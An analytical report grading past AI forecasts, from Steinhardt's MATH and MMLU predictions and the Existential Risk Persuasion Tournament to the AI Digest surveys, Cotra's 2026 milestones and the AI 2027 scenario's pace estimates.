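The Metaculus crowd's final MATH forecast was less accurate than its forecast in July 2022. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a closing median of 76.3%, and the result was just below the middle half of the crowd's final distribution. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* records a closing median of 86.6% for MMLU, which was almost exactly right. But the forecasters probably relied on GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which OpenAI had published in March 2023.

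Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. He attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, and about 8 points to teaching it to set out solutions step by step. He subtracted a point because the model had seen less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. He had listed most of these sources in advance, but had forgotten that a larger model is usually trained on more data too.

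In a comment on the results, one contestant said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People inside one company therefore already knew part of what outsiders were trying to predict.

### Were the researchers better or worse?

After the first year, Steinhardt had the impression that his fellow AI experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters had. The 2023 results reversed that view. He ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd first, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mistakenly attaches his first-year impression to the second-year results.

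He offered two explanations for the change. Experts who register a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who do not. Experts may also think harder when they have to write down a number and can win a little money. By contrast, the poor expert "forecasts" he remembered from the previous year were remarks in hallways.

The ranking was provisional because the tournament had no questions for 2023 and Steinhardt had to compare its forecasts for 2024 with what the Metaculus crowd expected a year later. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, nearly the same as his 80.7%. Their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%, so they were more confident than he was that the score would not go much higher.

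Sarma and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Two questions are limited evidence for that, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and GPT-4's results determined both answers. Earlier results also make it hard to say that forecasters always underestimate AI. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of a different Metaculus tournament cited a review of 64 older AI questions on the platform. The review found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

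### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second contest ran from June to October 2022 and had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A post by Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other large threats. Here, "domain experts" means those answering questions in their own field. Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written arguments in teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and for arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions about events too far in the future to score directly, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

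Some participants knew about Steinhardt's first results, and one took the MATH score "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Others missed the news at first. In the opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. The superforecasters raised their forecasts before the tournament ended.

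By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI performance. Three of these were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. For the three test scores, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one.

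| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Their estimates were still usually too low, although it isn't surprising when an event with a 43.5% chance happens. The group of experts may also have been very small. Only nine AI specialists answered the tournament's question on the date of advanced AI, and five answered one on AGI.

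### Olympiad gold

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model was tested in two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, with no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said the model was not built specially for the Olympiad.

Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, the lowest of the four. Well-informed people outside the tournament were not much closer. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance in February 2022, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. The tournament's experts gave almost the same probability.

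Metaculus opened a question on Olympiad gold in March 2021. In mid-2022, its forecasters expected a gold in about ten years, then shortened that to about seven. Their median forecast later reached June 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021). The 2025 results did not settle that question because, unlike the tournament's, it requires the winning system to be open-source.

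AI's gold medals were much less surprising by the time they happened. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-equivalent score. But in May Google had announced that one of its systems had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats the gold medals as confirmation of an ability that AI systems had already shown. The 2022 forecasters had been wrong about the three years before that summer, when most of the progress took place.

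### Four surprises or one?

It is tempting to combine the four probabilities by multiplying them. For the superforecasters this gives

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it gives

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020,

or 1 in 500. Taken literally, the first number would mean that the superforecasters' view of AI was almost certainly wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the questions are independent, meaning that learning one answer would not change the probability of the others. These four are far from independent, because they all measure what language models can do. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a further-trained version of it set the MATH record. Forecasters also treated the questions as connected. The Metaculus forecast date for Olympiad gold moved up by about three years around the time of the Minerva result,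 although Minerva had not been tested on the Olympiad.

At the other extreme, the chance of all four outcomes cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The joint probability is therefore at most 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for the experts.

A simple example shows how correlation raises the joint probability without changing any of the individual ones. Suppose the superforecasters had thought there was a 5% chance that language models would improve much faster than usual. If that happened, the MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad outcomes would have chances of 90%, 80%, 90% and 40%. The chance of getting all four is then

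0.05 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1 in 77. The other 95% of cases, with ordinary progress, add almost nothing to this, because four separate long shots would have to come off. They do supply the rest of each individual probability. For MATH, fast progress accounts for 4.5 percentage points (5% of 90%), and a 5% chance under ordinary progress accounts for the remaining 4.8. The superforecasters could have held exactly the views in the table and still found the combined result more than 400 times as likely as multiplication suggests.

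The 5% is invented, and nobody asked the superforecasters for a joint forecast. But there must have been some dependence of this kind, and a 1 in 77 chance for what actually happened is still a bad miss. One wrong belief about the pace of language models could produce such a miss.

The comparison between the two groups needs the same correction. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which question is used. This is moderate evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

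### The other resolved questions

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Only four of the questions, about a tenth, were about AI, so a clear lead on them might not show in the overall average.

That lead may also mean less than it seems, because on the green technology questions, progress was slower than both groups had forecast and the experts were further off.

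| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters did not, or they may have shared the climate experts' optimism about their own field and happened to work in one where optimism turned out to be right. The tournament's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

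Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have done very badly on MATH.

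The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. Steinhardt's successful 2022 forecasts also relied heavily on extending trends, though he had to judge how much to slow them down. Without that adjustment, his MATH calculation would have been more than 15 points too high.

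The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, above all about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer higher or lower estimates. The paper also found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so near-term questions could do little to test the views that set them apart.

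Some of the long-range answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that world economic output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070. They gave the same event only a 5% chance by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

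The next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

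## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One-year forecasts should be more accurate than ten-year forecasts, and they can be checked sooner. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI, is a good recent test. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and public concern about AI for the end of 2025.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

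Most respondents already followed AI closely. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and in their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

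| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level shown | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
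| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the records rose by an average of 40 points. The median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, a quarter of the error from predicting no change. Short-range forecasts aren't always this accurate. Hypermind's forecasters badly missed the 2022 MATH score less than a year ahead. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems. Soon after they answered, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%,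 the level they had expected at the end of 2030.

### Behind the benchmark forecasts

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right partly because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to the rankings in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project (which wrote *AI 2027* and helped run the survey), 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The early median was about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score of 24% passed it before 2025 began. The later median was about 10 points too high. Epoch AI thinks people read slightly too much into o3's sudden jump. The later forecasters were also starting from OpenAI's own measurement, but o3 never scored much above 19% on Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome.

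The o3 announcement may also explain why SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Some respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range, and took 72% as the current record. OpenAI had reported that figure for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey allowed one. By their rule, the record was still only 70% in May 2025. Respondents also noted, correctly, that companies trained their models specifically to do well on this benchmark. Epoch AI found no convincing reason why scores stopped near 81%, and suspected it might just be chance.

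The Cybench forecast had the largest error of the benchmark forecasts. Some of the respondents who explained their answers had ignored the trend and relied on how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected companies not to publicise high scores, since a model that excels at hacking contests invites scrutiny. The organisers had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point rise from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large.

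Two of the outcomes are inexact. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which nobody tested, might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from somewhat different tests.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The largest miss that mattered was in the revenue forecasts. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $9 billion by the end of 2025 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*), but its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion (*Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Some respondents may have confused the two measures. This probably wasn't common, because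 the organisers supplied annualised figures as a starting point, and only two of the 33 people who gave reasons were clearly thinking of full-year revenue.

A better explanation combines an old baseline with growth that almost nobody expected. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline shown, while the outcome was 4.75 times the correct one. The miss therefore splits into two factors:

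(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9.

The outdated baseline and the low growth estimate contributed about equally to the error. Epoch AI attributes more of it to the growth estimate, noting that even a tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also have corrected for the baseline, because the organisers had given its date and mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which implied a higher annualised figure by December.

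The same people overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by about half. People who spend their days thinking about AI, and mostly see a real chance of catastrophe, may find it hard to imagine how little others think about it.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three outcomes counted as "yes". The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and most of the error comes from the weapons question. Counting that question as "yes" involved some judgment. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and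 in May Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved.

### Calibration and AGI dates

On each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions with numerical answers was 77%, close to the ideal 80%. But all these forecasts were about the same seven outcomes, so a different year could easily have produced a much worse average.

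Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI reports mean forecasting scores of −0.014 for those with early dates and +0.059 for those with later ones, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, but someone who agrees with him could still expect rapid gains on benchmarks if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

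Respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who gave earlier dates. This weakens the AI Futures Project's inference, which it admitted was naive, that AI seems on course to reach human level in 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. It closed on January 25. The organisers published a progress report on the first survey in May 2025, but they don't seem to have published interim results for the 2026 survey.

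### Cotra's numbers for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, came third in the 2025 survey, but her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. On January 14, 2026, she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Most extended an existing trend, and she gave ranges from her 20th to her 80th percentile.

| Measure | Level in January | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
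|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| FrontierMath, original problems | about 41% | about 80% | 94% (September) |
| 50% time horizon on software tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | about 12 hours (February), then hard to measure |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion ($60–300 billion) | about $131 billion without xAI |

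The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. The record score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's forecast of 169 matched another year at that rate. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The record has therefore risen by 20 points, where she expected 15. The extra five points equal about four months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onward. The miss is fairly small, because scores for individual models are uncertain, with 90% ranges about five points wide for some earlier record holders.

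She expected a FrontierMath score slightly below the 85% that an index of 169 implied, because progress usually slows near a benchmark's maximum. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 87% by June, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports.

The time-horizon forecast became outdated fastest. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that 24 hours already looked much too low. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. It may never be possible to score the original forecast exactly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities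 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities METR tests were also getting harder to measure.

Her revenue forecast for 2026 has so far been much more accurate than the one for 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. The total of about $131 billion is 19% above Cotra's median of $110 billion and well within her range. However, it combines figures from dates a month apart, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Cotra described her median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure. A fivefold increase would be $152 billion, and the increase so far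 is about 4.3-fold.

Revenue forecasts can also be too high, even when they cover less than a year and the forecasters can see the company's accounts. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

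### Ten tasks

Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. On August 13 she scored all ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Fable and Sol, two of the AI models whose progress she was judging.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
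|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
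| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |

AI progressed fastest in mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the systems that earned gold-medal scores all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. By August, AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs that a computer could check. Cotra had planned to count this as success on the harder task too, until several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. That objection was about the writing, and the mathematics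 has since moved further ahead of her forecast, with Todd counting hundreds of open problems settled by October.

Results in games depended on how much was new to the model. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire 2, which came out after her forecast, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

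AI made the least progress on the party and the wedding. Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone publicising it. Sol's assessment was that this was doubtful, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's. She was much surer that no AI had organised a wedding, since people would pay for such a service and she would have heard about the first one. She attributed the limited progress to AI's poor reliability and judgment in long real-world projects. Later evidence from office work is consistent with this explanation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the capabilities index, on Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

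The film tasks were also not clearly achieved. An AI-made short, *Thanksgiving Day*, won the public vote at the Frame Forward festival, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The cinema chain AMC declined to screen it after a backlash. Cotra's task is also harder, because an AI must make the whole film from a single paragraph.

Overall she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count can't confirm this, because the result depends on the two doubtful cases. She expected five successes by the end of the year, four on the easier tasks and one on the harder ones. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by August, so an even pace would have produced three. There were four if we include the doubtful cases, a third more than expected, and two if we don't. Her estimate rests more on how far AI had exceeded her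 forecast in mathematics. She also pointed out that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

AI may have sped up its own development, which would make forecasts based on older trends too low. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated this at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration. The acceleration is much clearer when METR includes unreleased Anthropic models, which outside forecasters could not have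 seen.

In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. That has not happened at OpenAI, at least. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and says humans remain central to the work. If the year ends without full automation, Cotra's Brier score on the question will be 0.01, but a forecaster who said 1% will have scored only slightly better.

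### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. It grades its own predictions a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half. Of the ten in the latest batch, from 2025, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses.

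The forecasters publish all their misses, which most commentators don't do. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do but 38% on investment and on geopolitics. They often got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

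But we can't judge the forecasters by their overall hit rate, because they did not state probabilities. A rate of 48% is excellent calibration if they were about 50% sure of each prediction, and terrible if they were 90% sure. The rate also depends on which predictions they chose to make. They defend 48% by arguing that most of their predictions were of unlikely events. Some clearly were, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML reaching a market value of $500 billion within a year, when it ended at about $165 billion. Others were safe, such as the 2019 prediction that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, when the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. Both kinds count equally in the total. If only one in five of Cotra's 20% tasks came true, her forecasts would look like a failure by this method, though that is exactly the rate she forecast.

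Grading adds more uncertainty. In 2021 the forecasters predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit when a model with about a fifth of the parameters scored 89.5% against 90.9%, though on a strict reading the prediction failed on both size and score. They published the reasons for their verdicts, so readers can regrade the list, but nobody can recover how confident they were in each prediction. None of the nine predictions for 2027 has a probability either, and the scorecard lists one only as "AGI 2027".

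## The AI 2027 scenario and forecasts from task length

A scenario can be right about most of its details and still be wrong about the event that matters most. In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an early scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI year by year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges it almost entirely right, although he was by then helping Kokotajlo with his next scenario. The errors Alexander lists are small for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not appeared by 2025.

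Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In this scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, around the end of that year.

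Despite the title, most of the authors expected all this to happen somewhat later than 2027. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was 2028. (The two can differ when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.) His co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", which means there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly.

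### Grading by pace

The AI Futures Project grades the scenario with a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single dated event, the calculation is

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that the group's own figure was 44%, so their calculation must have differed somewhat from this one. By then, private-market prices were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario had for April 2026, and he considered valuation about on trend. A few funding rounds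 can change this pace estimate a lot.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

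| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027 predicted that the coding benchmark score would rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Revenue was slightly higher than AI 2027 predicted.

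The worst result, a pace of 17%, was for research speed-up, or "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software research. Second Thoughts pointed out that this is arguably the most important number in the scenario, because everything that happens in 2027 depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point. They had come to think that AI was helping less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time, but they still measured progress from their original estimate.

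Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the authors thought uplift was 1.20 at the start and predicted 1.40 a year later, but now believe it started at 1.05 and reached 1.23. It rose by 0.18 instead of the predicted 0.20, or 90% of the expected speed. Measured from the original estimate of 1.20, the rise would be only 0.03, or 15% of the expected speed. In this example, the authors overestimated how useful AI was but predicted its rate of improvement more accurately.

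The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, few people used them, and coding agents started to work more like employees. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. They had assumed that one company would be three to nine months ahead of the others, but the race was closer than that.

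In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace from 65% to about 75%, with a range of 70% to 90%. They also dropped the predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and about computing power in late 2025. Retiring old predictions makes sense, but it means the rise is not a clean measure of acceleration. They counted the "China Wakes Up" part of the scenario as a miss because the Chinese government had not merged its companies' AI projects. Their biggest measured error was about how much public attention AI would get.

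The scenario's decisive events begin in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and end 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, they would begin after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, so they would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Both estimates assume that the story is right and only its speed is wrong. Second Thoughts points out that a good match in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence for that assumption, since people who expect no explosion in 2027 predicted much the same for those two years. Lifland, however, thinks that careful observers will find evidence that separates the two views before any explosion starts.

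### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo has published his median forecast often enough to show how it changed, but the milestones in the table differ. An "Automated Coder" is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is harder to achieve, since the company would have to prefer losing all its human researchers to giving up the AI.

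| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline", and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own date was now around 2030. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than the steady shift toward earlier dates seen in most long-range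 forecasts. The August forecasts were very uncertain. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The most dramatic revision came in November, after METR studied the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. If METR is right, that forecast was too low and has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

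That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

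### How METR measures task length

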